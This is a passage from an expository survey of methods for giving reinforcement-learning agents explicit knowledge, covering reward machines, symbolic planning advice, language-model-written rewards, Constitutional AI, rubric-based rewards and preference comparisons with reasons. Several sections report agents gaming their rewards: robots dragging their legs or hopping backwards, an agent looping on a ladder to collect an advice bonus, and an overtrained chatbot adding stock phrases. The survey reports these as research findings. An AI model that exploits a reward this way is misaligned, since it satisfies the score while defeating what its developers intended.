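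Bad advice can delay this agent but can't mislead it permanently, because it eventually tries everything it can reach and then plans using only what it has learned about the world. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that it finds the best policy if actions have predictable results, and a nearly optimal one otherwise.

Advice had mixed effects in a single large room with a key, a door and patches of nails. Agents told to get the key, or to get the key and then go to the door, quickly found a policy that did so. But they took longer than an agent without advice to find the best policy, because they had explored less of their surroundings.

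The researchers also generated ten harder maps, each with four rooms in a row and many holes that ended the episode. Without advice, the agent never reached the last door in 50,000 steps, whereas the soccer players would have learned to score anyway. Advice to take every key to a door didn't help by itself, because the agent kept falling into holes. Advice to avoid holes and nails worked better, and combining the two worked best.

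However, this advice also has no effect once the agent has finished exploring. A robot whose reward doesn't depend on the badge would still end up ignoring it, so the owners have to put the order into the reward.

### Reward machines

The same four researchers do this with a *reward machine*, a small diagram that keeps track of the task and determines the reward. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a finite set of states, with one starting state and possibly some end states. Certain events move the machine from one state to another. In the simple version, the reward depends on the current state and the latest events. A separate program called the *labelling function* identifies which events have just occurred.

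Their own example is a robot that must fetch coffee and then take it to an office, and the badge task works the same way:

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No badge yet | Robot fetches the badge | Badge fetched | 0 |
| No badge yet | Robot enters the cold room | End | 0 |
| Badge fetched | Robot enters the cold room | End | 1 |

Nothing else changes the machine's state or earns a reward. The robot chooses its actions using both its observation and the machine's state. That state records whether the robot has fetched the badge, even when the badge is out of the camera's view. Given the machine's state, the reward doesn't depend on history, so ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms work.

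This also fixes the engineer's problem with the moving desk. With a discount factor of 0.99, the proper trip of 100 steps is worth about 0.37, and the shortcut is worth nothing. If someone moves the desk and adds 20 steps, the proper trip is still worth about 0.30. But the designers can still go wrong if they add other rewards. For example, they might give 10 for delivery and a penalty of 0.1 per step, without discounting. If a robot that breaks the rule after 40 steps ends with −4, it would do better to fail early than to make a proper trip of more than 140 steps, which would return less than −4.

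Because the agent knows how the machine works, it can also learn more from each action. Suppose the robot wanders into the cold room without the badge. It receives no reward, but it can tell from the machine that the same movement would have earned 1 if it had fetched the badge first. The program adds this imagined experience to the real one, so the robot starts learning the way to the cold room before it has found the badge. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that a basic learning algorithm that uses these imagined experiences still reaches the best policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

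They also let the agent learn a separate skill for each move between machine states. This can speed up learning but makes the agent short-sighted. If there were two badges, the robot would go to the nearer one, even if the other was on the way to the cold room.

The machine can also reward progress without giving the robot a reason to pick up the badge over and over. The designers assign each state a number called its *potential*, Φ, and add γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at every step. This kind of bonus never changes which policy is best. Suppose the potential is 0 before the robot has the badge and 1 afterwards, and the machine returns to its first state if the robot puts the badge down. With γ at 0.99, picking up the badge adds 0.99 to the reward and putting it down subtracts 1, so the robot gains nothing by repeating the two actions.

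Reward machines can represent sequences, loops and conditions, but their memory is limited because they have a fixed number of states. A machine with enough states can require the robot to deliver exactly three trays, but no reward machine can keep an unlimited count, such as how many times the robot has visited a room.

People can write a reward machine directly or have a program translate one from another formal language, such as temporal logic. They may also want to tell the agent things other than the reward. *RLang* (Rodriguez-Sanchez, Spiegel and colleagues, 2022) introduced one language for describing every part of a decision problem, including the goal, the effects of actions, useful skills and forbidden actions. The owners could forbid the robot to enter the cold room whenever it has no badge, which would remove that action from its choices. An RLang program can leave out anything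 its author doesn't know, and the agent learns the rest from experience. People can define simple terms in RLang, but terms that depend on camera images need additional Python code or a trained detector.

### When the rules are incomplete or wrong

People who write rules may leave something out or get something wrong. In a test from *Leveraging Approximate Symbolic Models for Reinforcement Learning via Skill Diversity* (Guan, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2022), a household robot has to get through a locked door. The person advising it knows that it needs a key but not that only one of the keys fits. The person also wrongly expects the door to stay open behind the robot, and may not know that the robot has to recharge on the way.

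The advice is a *symbolic planning model*, which lists actions, the facts that must be true before each one, and the facts it changes. A robot that followed the model exactly would pick up the nearest key, which is the wrong one. If it found the right key but didn't recharge, its battery would run out at the door. It could also never finish the step "pass through the door", because the step counts as finished only when the robot is in the next room and the door is still open.

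Guan and colleagues therefore use the model to find subgoals instead of having the robot carry out the model's actions. The subgoals are *landmarks*, facts that must become true at some point in every plan in the model, such as having a key and having the door open. The model also shows which subgoals must come before others. The robot then learns several ways to reach each subgoal, ideally including one that leaves it able to finish the task. For example, it learns to open the door with a flat battery and with a charged one.

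To keep the skills different, the program gives each one the reward

1 + α log p(skill | final state).

The last term is the logarithm of the probability of correctly guessing which skill the robot used, given the exact state in which it ended. Suppose α is 0.5. If two skills end equally often in the same state, that probability is 0.5 and each skill earns 0.65. If one of them learns to end in a different state, the guess becomes certain and each earns 1. A higher-level controller tries sequences of these skills and learns which ones complete the whole task.

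The researchers tested this in three simulated worlds. In one, a version of Minecraft, the agent had to build a ladder that took more wood than the model specified. In another, a game with the character Mario, the model left out a second key, a tube leading downstairs, and the fact that the ladder breaks after one use, so an agent that climbs down the ladder can't get back up.

With these faulty models, the method solved all the tasks with high success rates, averaged over ten runs. Four other methods failed, including following the model's plans, learning only one skill per landmark, and ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward for reaching the goal. When Guan and colleagues supplied complete and correct models, following the plans and learning one skill per landmark also succeeded every time. Their method's advantage was therefore that it worked despite mistakes in the models.

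The method can't handle every mistake in the model, because its guarantee requires at least one successful run to reach the facts in an order that some plan in the model allows. This condition fails if the model requires the robot to open the door before picking up the key. Guan and colleagues also warn that learning many different skills may be impractical in a large world, where final states can differ in many irrelevant ways.

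### An agent that asks for rules

People can wait to give advice until the agent runs into difficulty, instead of writing a complete model in advance. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025) built an agent that asks an expert for advice when it is most uncertain. The agent describes each situation with symbols such as "oxygen is low" or "the player is left of the ladder". For Atari games, another program finds these objects in the images.

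After each round of training, the agent plays some test episodes and calculates the *entropy* of its policy in every state it visits:

H(s) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s).

The entropy is 0.69 if the agent gives two actions a probability of 0.5 each, and 0.20 if it gives them 0.95 and 0.05. The agent asks about the state with the highest entropy until it has used up its questions.

The expert names one or more good actions and can also say which facts matter. In an example from the submarine game Seaquest, the agent describes its situation with eight facts, seven of which concern divers or the direction the submarine is facing. The expert advises the agent to move up and marks only "oxygen is low" as relevant. The agent can then apply the advice whenever oxygen is low. If the expert had marked nothing, the advice would apply only when all eight facts held again. In Najar and Chetouani's terms, marking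 the relevant fact turns contextual advice into something close to general advice.

The agent follows matching advice only some of the time during training, so it can still learn that another action is better. But it also raises the advised action's estimated value slightly above that of every alternative.

| Type of advice | Return, Kangaroo | Return, Seaquest | Agreement with rules, Kangaroo | Agreement with rules, Seaquest |
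|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 25% | 21% |
| Action only | 51 | 40 | 75% | 44% |
| Action and relevant facts | 55 | 110 | 100% | 75% |

*Results from Golivand and colleagues. The expert answered three questions for Kangaroo and five for Seaquest. The agreement figures for Kangaroo come from a version with a monkey that attacks the player.*

Marking the relevant facts nearly tripled the return in Seaquest but made little difference in Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her baby. Three other methods, two of which also use logical rules, scored zero in Kangaroo after the same 300,000 steps. The best of them averaged about 20 in Seaquest.

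These results have several limitations. The researchers removed most of the dangers from both games, and the competing methods with large neural components usually need millions of steps. GPT-5 wrote the rules for measuring agreement by describing what good players would probably do. Kangaroo had only four of these rules, so the rise from 25 to 100 per cent means agreement with three more rules.

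Golivand and colleagues also tried the seemingly harmless rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up". The advice inflated the value of going up, so the agent started climbing down the ladder in order to climb up again. The bonus for picking up the badge has the same fault. In the version of Kangaroo without any dangers, agents learned all three reference rules without help. They still learned all three with the ladder rule alone, but only two when the researchers also added intermediate rewards.

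An error in a general rule affects every state to which the rule applies. Marking relevant facts helped in Seaquest because low oxygen is a reason to go up whatever else is happening. The ladder rule lacked a condition it needed, such as "if you haven't already been to the top". A reward machine with a suitable potential would have prevented the loop, but only if someone had noticed that progress depended on history.

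### When the agent misjudges the situation

Even a correct rule can lead to the wrong behaviour if the agent misjudges whether the rule's conditions hold. Guan and colleagues' robot could cope with missing and false rules, but they assumed it could always tell whether a fact such as "the door is open" was true. Real detectors make mistakes, and if the warehouse robot wrongly registers that it has picked up the badge, its reward machine moves to the second state and rewards it for entering the cold room.

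Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that any learned grounding will be noisy. They suggest designing the rest of the system to tolerate errors, or letting the agent check with the user. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) takes the first approach, giving the agent a probability for each state of the reward machine instead of a single current state. In the paper's coffee example, the agent begins almost certain that it has no coffee. When it moves to the coffee machine, its sensor indicates coffee, but the probability that it has coffee rises only to 65 per cent because the sensor is unreliable.

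In their set-up, the reward is the increase in the probability of success minus the increase in the probability of failure. If the warehouse robot enters the cold room when it is 65 per cent sure that it has the badge, it gets 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. If it checks first and is 95 per cent sure when it enters, it gets 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, so it has a reason to check.

Parac and colleagues' agent also learns the machine from experience. It stores its sensor readings from each episode and whether the episode ended in success, in failure or without a result. A logic program searches for a simple machine that explains these records, giving less weight to the uncertain ones. If the machine's predictions no longer match how episodes end, the agent learns a new one. In simulated tasks with several levels of sensor noise, the agent did about as well as agents with correct machines written by hand, and better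 than agents that used a recurrent neural network to remember the past.

The agent still needs reliable information about whether it has succeeded or failed. It would have to be told each time it broke the badge rule, even though the owners could have explained the rule at the start. If the agent already has the owners' machine, it can use the same probabilities to follow it, which is probably the more useful part of the method for people who know the rule.

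### When there is no word for what matters

Rules also fail if the shared vocabulary lacks a term they need. Nobody has a precise definition of a smooth carry, so the owners can't put one in a reward machine. Kambhampati and colleagues don't expect them to, since people could still use clips for tacit skills. Alternatively, they could train a detector for the word "smooth" by showing the system examples of smooth and jerky carries. Other people could then use the word in rules such as "carry glass smoothly", and clips would only be needed to teach that one term.

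A missing term is harder to deal with when nobody realises it is missing. An agent may explain a person's behaviour in the terms it already has and never notice that a better explanation needs a new one. If the robot knows the words "badge" and "desk" but has no word for vials, it might conclude that every delivery has to go past the desk, when only deliveries of vials do. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the agent should always remain somewhat unsure of such conclusions. One of their earlier systems, which explains an agent's decisions to users, detects that its vocabulary is incomplete when it finds no explanation. This check wouldn't help with the vials, because the robot has found an explanation, even though it is wrong.

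An agent can sometimes learn to handle something its planning model leaves out. In one version of the household task, the model left out the battery, but the robot still learned to recharge because it had tried several ways of opening the door, and reaching the goal showed which one was right. Trying different skills won't reveal a requirement that the owners never mention and that doesn't affect the reward.

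### Whether learning would get there anyway

In a Communications of the ACM column, Kambhampati argues that refusing to give machines explicit knowledge was causing problems. For example, a commercially approved system for detecting melanoma was easily misled by surgical ink on the skin next to harmless moles, which any doctor could have told it to ignore. The most common defence of learning first is that explicit rules will eventually be unnecessary, because artificial neural networks might develop language and shared concepts as human brains did. Kambhampati replies "Perhaps", but adds that machines were still far from that point.

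The experiments partly support both sides, since the soccer players caught up without advice but the agents on the maps full of holes made no progress without it. Learning seems to make advice unnecessary when the agent is likely to find some reward on its own and can practice enough. But this applies only to advice about how to earn a reward, not to a requirement such as the badge rule, which the reward and training data may leave out.

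Writing a rule down also lets people check it. The owners can read the three lines of their reward machine to see whether the rule is correct, but they may have nothing to read if the robot learned the same rule from data.

Kambhampati's estimate of how far away machines were has proved less accurate. Within a few years of the 2021 column, language models trained mostly on data were following instructions written in ordinary words. They accept explicit knowledge much as McCarthy wanted, although nobody gave them a formal language for it. But a written instruction affects a language model only through what the model has learned, whereas a reward machine with correct labels gives no reward for the forbidden shortcut.

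## Turning plain-language instructions and principles into training signals

People can give instructions in ordinary language without first choosing and learning a formal notation. Someone can write "Fetch the badge before you enter the cold room" and add an exception or a reason in the next sentence. Until recently, no program could reliably interpret such instructions. Language models trained on huge amounts of text now supply much of the vocabulary that designers used to build by hand, and models that also take images supply some of the grounding.

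### English advice for soccer players

Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues (2004), in *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice*, tried to use English advice without such models. In their simulated soccer task, three players keep the ball away from two opponents inside a 20-metre square. The players earn a constant reward while they keep the ball, so the estimated value of an action is the expected time until they lose it.

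One half of the project translated English into CLang, a formal language in which teams at a coaching competition had written rules for simulated players. The researchers wrote English versions of 500 of these rules, and a program learned from the pairs how to replace phrases with pieces of CLang. In "If player 2 has the ball, player 2 should pass to player 10", it would replace the first clause with a condition, then replace "pass to player 10" with an action, and then join the two into a rule. It translated about a third of new sentences without errors and got most of the others mostly right.

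The other half fed CLang rules to the players. Whenever a rule's condition held, the program added 2 to the value of a recommended action or subtracted 2 from the value of a discouraged one. Suppose a player has learned to value passing at 9 and holding the ball at 8. A rule in favour of holding raises the 8 to 10, so the player holds. If holding turns out badly, learning can lower the original 8 to 6, which cancels the advice.

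The rule "hold the ball if no opponent is within 8 metres" led to consistently longer possession, although the players didn't learn any faster. Two rules about when to pass also helped, but a rule against passing along the edges helped in only one of five trials. Combining rules usually worked less well than using one alone, perhaps because two rules that recommend different actions cancel each other out.

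Kuhlmann and colleagues tested translation and learning separately, so no player learned from an English sentence. If the two had been connected, many sentences would have reached the players with errors, because only a third of translations were fully correct. The vocabulary was also limited to what CLang's designers had included, and the researchers gave the players all-round vision so that they could always tell whether a rule's condition held.

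Translation into formal languages has since improved a great deal, but it still isn't dependable. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI systems that write programs for robots, describes ViLaIn, a 2024 system that turns instructions into formal planning problems. At least 99 per cent of its output followed the grammar of the planning language, but in the hardest setting only 58 per cent of the problems led to a valid plan.

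### A language model writes the reward

A language model can also write the reward function itself. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, set up a loop that most later systems have followed:

1. *Writing.* GPT-4 receives a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that lists the available variables, such as the positions of a robot's fingertips. It writes 16 different reward functions.
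2. *Training.* A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a new policy on each one.
3. *Reading the results.* A separate task score, the *fitness function*, identifies the best policy. A program then describes in text how each term of that policy's reward changed during training.
4. *Revising.* GPT-4 reads the best reward function together with this description and writes 16 new versions.

Each search lasts five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task, so a single task could require training 400 policies. Describing the individual terms matters because a low score alone doesn't show which term caused it. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the task score, results on one set of tasks fell by an average of 28.6 per cent.

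Eureka's rewards matched or beat those of human experts on 24 of 29 simulated tasks, and it did even better when it started from an expert's reward. Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which variables matter but are less good at building a reward out of them. If so, a good way to use people's explicit knowledge is to have them name the variables that matter and let the model find the formula and the weights.

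But the loop still needs a fitness function. If the warehouse owners score only whether the tray arrives, the search will favour rewards that produce quick deliveries, with or without the badge. Alternatively, a person can watch the trained agent and describe what is wrong. Ma and colleagues taught a simulated humanoid to run this way. It ran slightly slower than the one trained on Eureka's best automatic reward, but a large majority of 20 viewers preferred it.

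*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) also used such remarks. Its rewards did about as well as or better than expert-written ones on 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks. On a block-stacking task, two rounds of remarks raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100 per cent, provided that the model was given an expert's reward for another task before its first attempt. The researchers gave these remarks themselves, but without referring to the code.

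In newer systems, a second model does the watching. Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, had one model write rewards while another watched videos of the trained robots and described what was wrong. ROOT also keeps a record of every attempt, so it can return to an earlier reward if a revision makes things worse. The researchers compared it with several methods, including LAPP, which learns a reward from a language model's preferences between recorded runs. The tasks included three gaits for a four-legged robot:

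| Method | Trot | Pace | Canter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 80% | 75% | 1% |
| Text2Reward | 78% | 78% | 68% |
| LAPP | 0% | 7% | 71% |
| ROOT | 87% | 78% | 71% |

*Accuracy of simulated gaits, from Sadikoglu and colleagues. The measure for canter differs from the one for trot and pace.*

Without the record of earlier attempts, average accuracy on three of the harder tasks fell from 51 to 11 per cent, and without the video feedback as well it fell to 2 per cent. These figures are for one selected policy per method and task, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the search were repeated.

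*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the best earlier rewards, and it gives the model different roles, such as proposing unusual rewards or cautiously improving the best one. Across six tasks, R2E averaged 2.49 and Eureka 1.46, on a scale where the benchmark's hand-written rewards score 1. Much of this lead comes from a cabinet-opening task on which the hand-written reward did very badly. Without that task, the averages would be about 1.36 for R2E and 1.13 for Eureka.

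A one-sentence instruction can change what these systems produce. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that a four-legged robot trained on a reward from Eureka didn't move forward outside the simulator. Eureka's successor, DrEureka, added an instruction to consider safety when writing the reward, and the resulting policy walked at 1.21 metres per second under otherwise similar training conditions.

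A reward program can only use the variables it is given. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) warns that code can be precise and still miss the intended behaviour if its variables leave out something important. If no variable records the badge, for example, even a model that interprets the badge rule correctly can't write it into the reward.

### From a written principle to a reward model

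Language models can also judge behaviour against a text without turning the text into code. The best-known method of this kind is *Constitutional AI*, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) developed at the AI company Anthropic to train a chatbot to avoid harmful answers without human labels for harm. They wrote a short list of principles, which they called a constitution.

The researchers started with an assistant trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The assistant answered, criticised its answer using a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote it. A new model then learned to imitate the rewritten answers. This gave the next stage, reinforcement learning, a better starting point, because it can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces.

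The second stage turned the principles into comparisons:

1. The new model wrote two answers to the same prompt.
2. A program drew one of 16 principles at random. One of them asked which answer was less harmful and which a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.
3. Another language model read the conversation, the principle and both answers, and answered a multiple-choice question about which was better.
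4. The program recorded the probabilities that this model gave to the two options.
5. A reward model learned to predict these judgements, and the chatbot trained on its scores, as in ordinary preference training.

Suppose the judging model gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B 0.2, with the rest going to other words. Scaled to add up to 1, these become 0.75 and 0.25. They replace the weights μ₁ and μ₂ in the 2017 method, which were 1 and 0 for a clear choice. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best fit to this label makes answer A's reward higher than answer B's by ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.10. A label of 1 and 0 would keep pushing the two rewards apart. Bai and colleagues found that the graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones.

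The judging model produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. People would need roughly 150 to 250 hours to make that many at the three to five seconds contractors took to compare clips in 2017, and reading two answers usually takes longer. The reward model also learned from 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness, which people still made themselves.

Crowdworkers rated the resulting chatbot as less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels. The test favoured it somewhat, because the researchers told the crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones, while the older human labels had often rewarded evasion. Written principles make such a mistake easier to correct, because a developer can rewrite a principle and rerun the comparisons instead of collecting new human labels.

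An agent can therefore learn a stated rule from comparisons if whoever makes them understands the rule, as the contractors who taught the Ant robot did. The warehouse owners could give a judging model the principle "prefer the delivery in which the robot fetched the badge before entering the cold room", as long as both the judge and the reward model receive whole deliveries as input. Inferring the principle from the comparisons is a separate problem.

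### Scoring answers against a rubric

A comparison combines everything the judge noticed into one choice. A *rubric* keeps the parts separate by listing criteria for a good answer, as a teacher might when marking an exam. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used a different rubric for every question. A judging model checks each criterion, and the reward is

total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria.

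One question in their medical dataset asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents but recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting too quickly is risky. A shortened version of the rubric, with the weights that the researchers used in training, shows how the scoring works:

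| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 milliequivalents | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Applies the correct formula | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Notes that the condition is severe | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Mentions the danger of correcting too fast | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 2.6 / 3.9 = 0.67 | 2.9 / 3.9 = 0.74 |

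Answer B scores higher even though it doesn't recommend the right dose. Calling a criterion "essential" only gives it a larger weight, so an answer that misses it can make up the points on other criteria, just as the warehouse robot could make up for the missing badge with a shorter trip. In a second version of the method, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10. This version did better overall and lets the judge treat a wrong dose as decisive, but nobody can see exactly how the judge weighed the criteria.

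For each question, the model in training writes 16 answers, and the algorithm makes those with higher rewards more likely. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small language model in this way and tested it on 1,000 medical conversations:

| What the model learned from | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| A judge's overall score, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| A judge's score after reading a reference answer | 31.7% |
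| Rubrics written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model with reference answers | 35.9% |

Splitting the judgement into criteria helped even without a reference answer, and expert knowledge added a few more points. In a separate test, rubrics with only the essential criteria scored 34.9 per cent, full rubrics scored 37.2 per cent, and full rubrics without importance labels scored 38.8 per cent. Listing enough criteria therefore seems to matter more than weighting them carefully. Using one generic rubric for every question worked less well than using rubrics written for each question.

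The medical test uses rubrics and a judging model, which probably favours models trained the same way. But rubric training in science also improved results on a multiple-choice test, by up to 7 per cent relative to training on a judge's overall score.

Gunjal and colleagues left tool use and other agent tasks to future work. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) studies agents, using feedback from subject experts. *Dense* rewards give an agent more frequent guidance than a single judgment of the outcome.

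### How a developer uses written principles in 2026

Anthropic still trains its Claude models with a constitution, but the document has changed. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the values and behaviour the company wants. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026), earlier versions listed standalone rules, while this one explains the reasons for its principles so that the model can apply them in new situations. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that some fixed prohibitions remain, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons.

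Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes how Claude uses the constitution to generate data that can help train later versions. The data include material that helps a model learn and understand the constitution, conversations where it might be relevant, answers that fit its values, and rankings of possible answers. The rankings resemble the comparisons of 2022, while the other data let a model learn from the text and from examples of following it.

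### When the words leave room for the wrong behaviour

Ordinary language is often vague, and a model may settle on one meaning without anyone noticing. In a test by Xie and colleagues, the instruction to make a four-legged robot lie down didn't specify which way up it should be, and the first policy produced the wrong orientation. A model may also add requirements. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a model-written reward for walking that penalised speeds above 1 metre per second, although the task had no such limit.

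One reply is that people can correct the wording once they see the result. In the first case, a remark about which way up the robot should be was enough to fix the problem. With formal notation, the user would have had to decide this beforehand, which is impractical if they haven't thought of it yet. Another option is to have the model translate the instruction into formal logic and test the result. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes systems that do this and discard any specification that known successful runs don't support.

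Even when an instruction is clearly worded, an agent can satisfy the reward but not the intention. Sadikoglu and colleagues give the example of a robot that should trot forward but instead pulls itself along with its front legs and drags the back ones. Similarly, when Bai and colleagues trained a chatbot with Constitutional AI for too long, it began adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to harmful prompts. The phrases sounded kind, in line with the principles, whether or not they suited the conversation.

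Developers usually respond by looking at the behaviour and revising the text. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage preachy or excessive reactions, which seemed to help. But developers have to notice the problem first, and they may miss it if they look only at a numerical score. The simulated humanoids, for example, earned high rewards for hopping backwards or rocking in place.

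### When the judging model is wrong

A judging model can interpret a principle correctly and still misjudge behaviour. In the gait experiments, LAPP's trotting policy scored zero for accuracy, yet a panel of three models rated it 3.94 out of 5 from videos. Its pacing policy got 4.17 with an accuracy of 7 per cent. Sadikoglu and colleagues conclude that such ratings can't establish whether a robot coordinates its legs correctly. The panel rated the policies only after training, but training a policy on similar ratings would do little to improve its gait.

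Asking the judge narrower questions reduces the problem. Gunjal and colleagues had models of several sizes choose between a good medical answer and a deliberately worsened one. Every model chose correctly more often with a rubric, and the smallest models improved most. Limiting the judge's certainty can also help. When Bai and colleagues had their judging model reason in words before choosing, it assigned nearly all the probability to one answer, and the chatbot learned to give more extreme answers. Limiting the recorded probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent made the chatbot behave better.

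Where a program can check a requirement, developers don't need a model to judge it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in which using automatic checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones gave better results than using either alone. The warehouse owners could have a program check the door log for the badge and a model judge from the video how smoothly the robot carried the tray.

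## Comparisons and ratings that come with reasons

Someone who compares two videos of the warehouse robot often knows why one is better. They may have noticed that only the left robot stopped at the front desk, but the comparison records just "left". Several research groups therefore ask for a short reason along with the comparison. People still don't have to write a reward or a full set of rules, and the reason helps the program identify which difference between the clips decided the answer.

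### Asking which feature mattered

The simplest way to collect a reason is a multiple-choice question. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) had people compare two simulated car trips and then name the feature most responsible for their choice. The reward was a weighted sum of seven features, such as speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane. The program had to work out the weights.

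For each possible set of weights, it calculates how likely a person with those weights would be to name a feature f. This probability is proportional to

exp(β · weight of f · size of the difference between the clips in f),

where β measures how reliably people answer. Suppose the left carry beats the right one by 2 units of smoothness and 2 units of speed. One theory about the person gives smoothness a weight of 0.9 and speed a weight of 0.1, and a rival theory reverses them. Both theories put the left clip ahead by 2, so the comparison can't tell them apart. But with β at 1, the first theory gives "smoothness" a probability of 0.83 as the reason, while the rival gives it only 0.17. If both theories were equally likely beforehand and the person names smoothness, the first now has a probability of 83 per cent.

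Ten students each answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 with reasons. The program learned a reward from each set, and the students then judged the resulting driving. They chose the car taught with reasons 74 per cent of the time. Naming a feature as the reason was extra work, so more plain comparisons in the same time might have done as well.

In a pilot study, people also seemed to compare more accurately when they had to give a reason. Basu and colleagues estimated the reliability of the comparisons at 5.65 with reasons and 1.6 without. At these values, if two trips differ by 0.5 in reward, people would pick the better one 94 per cent of the time with reasons and 69 per cent without. Part of this difference may be due to how the program chooses trips, because when it asks for reasons it selects trips that differ in only a few features.

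Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, also learn from what people leave out. Their participants chose between mushrooms with six features, such as colour, texture and smell. If someone prefers a mushroom for its colour, the program treats the other five features as irrelevant to that choice. It swaps those features between the two mushrooms and keeps the same answer. Each of the five can be swapped or left alone, so one answer can yield up to 32 training pairs, including the original.

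In a study with 36 people, this produced more accurate rewards from the same number of examples, especially when few features mattered. People who described the important features did not take significantly longer than people who only compared mushrooms, but people who had to compare every feature did. But with 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The participants also knew for certain which features mattered because they could see the reward formula, which someone judging a carry by eye does not have.

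### Pointing at the relevant objects

An agent that sees only images has no ready-made list of features. Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, let the trainer point at objects instead. In their system, EXPAND, the trainer watches a recording, rates actions as good or bad, and shows which objects matter. In the racing game Enduro, for example, an object detector outlines the cars and lanes and tracks them between frames, so the trainer only has to deselect the irrelevant ones. EXPAND uses the outlines to convert the trainer's labels into rectangles in the image. This is a small version of the symbolic interface that Kambhampati and colleagues argue for.

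The program then makes several copies of the image and blurs everything outside the rectangles, by a different amount in each copy. Blurring hides detail without adding anything new, whereas a black patch might look like an object in some games. The copies serve two purposes in training:

- The trainer's verdict applies to them as well. A "good" action should have the highest estimated value, and a "bad" one should fall below the best alternative by at least a fixed margin.
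- The network pays a penalty if its estimates for a blurred copy differ from those for the original, so it learns to ignore whatever the trainer left out.

The researchers first used a simulated trainer on a taxi game and four Atari games, where the agent also received the game's own reward. In the taxi game and Pong, EXPAND learned to play almost perfectly with about 35 per cent less practice and feedback than agents taught by ratings alone. In Montezuma's Revenge, it did no better than one of the methods that used only ratings. Blurring or cropping images without regard to the labels didn't help, and made results worse in some games, so the gain came from knowing what mattered in the images and not merely from having more of them.

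People then taught the agent to play Enduro for up to 30 minutes per run. They gave an average of 2,405 plain ratings or 2,026 ratings with objects, and the agents that received the objects did clearly better. There were only three runs of each kind.

This sort of reason is too coarse for the badge rule. A person can draw a rectangle around the badge to show the robot where to pay attention, but the rectangle doesn't convey that the robot must fetch the badge before going in. If the badge is in a closed drawer, the person can't draw a rectangle around it at all.

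### Asking for more or less of a quality

People can often name a change they want even when they can't define the result. For example, someone may want a household robot to walk more softly at night without being able to describe a natural walk. *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022) presents a system for such cases, which lie between explicit and tacit knowledge. The person watches the robot and asks for more or less of a named quality, such as softness or step size, until the behaviour is right.

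Engineers first rank about 200 clips for each quality. From these rankings, the system learns to score how strongly a clip shows the quality, using the Bradley–Terry formula with "softer" in place of "better". It then learns a reward that takes a list of target scores and rises as the behaviour gets closer to them. This step needs no more human labels, because the scores already show which of two clips is closer to a target. When the person asks for a softer walk, the program raises the target softness score, and each request narrows the range of possible targets. If 0 is too low and 8 is too high, it tries 4.

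The researchers tested this in simulation on a walking robot, a robot arm, a car changing lanes and a snake, with 20 randomly drawn target behaviours for each. The system reached at least 80 per cent of the targets on every task, and successful attempts took an average of 2.5 to 6.4 requests. Learning from comparisons took an average of 85 to 162 answers on three of the tasks and almost always failed on the snake.

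The test suited the system because the researchers defined each target by the same qualities that the requests could adjust. Preparing the qualities takes work, which is worthwhile only if enough people reuse them. The system had trouble near the extremes, such as very soft movement. A second version, which makes one small change at a time, can in principle handle any number of qualities, but it succeeded less often.

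### Turning a reason into a direction

The next step is to let people give reasons in their own words, without a list of features or qualities. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough to store toys. In every comparison the large box is red and the small one is blue, and the person always prefers the large one, so a reward model can predict every answer from colour alone. Given a large blue box and a small red one, it may then assign a higher reward to picking up the small one. Tien and colleagues had described such misleading correlations in 2023.

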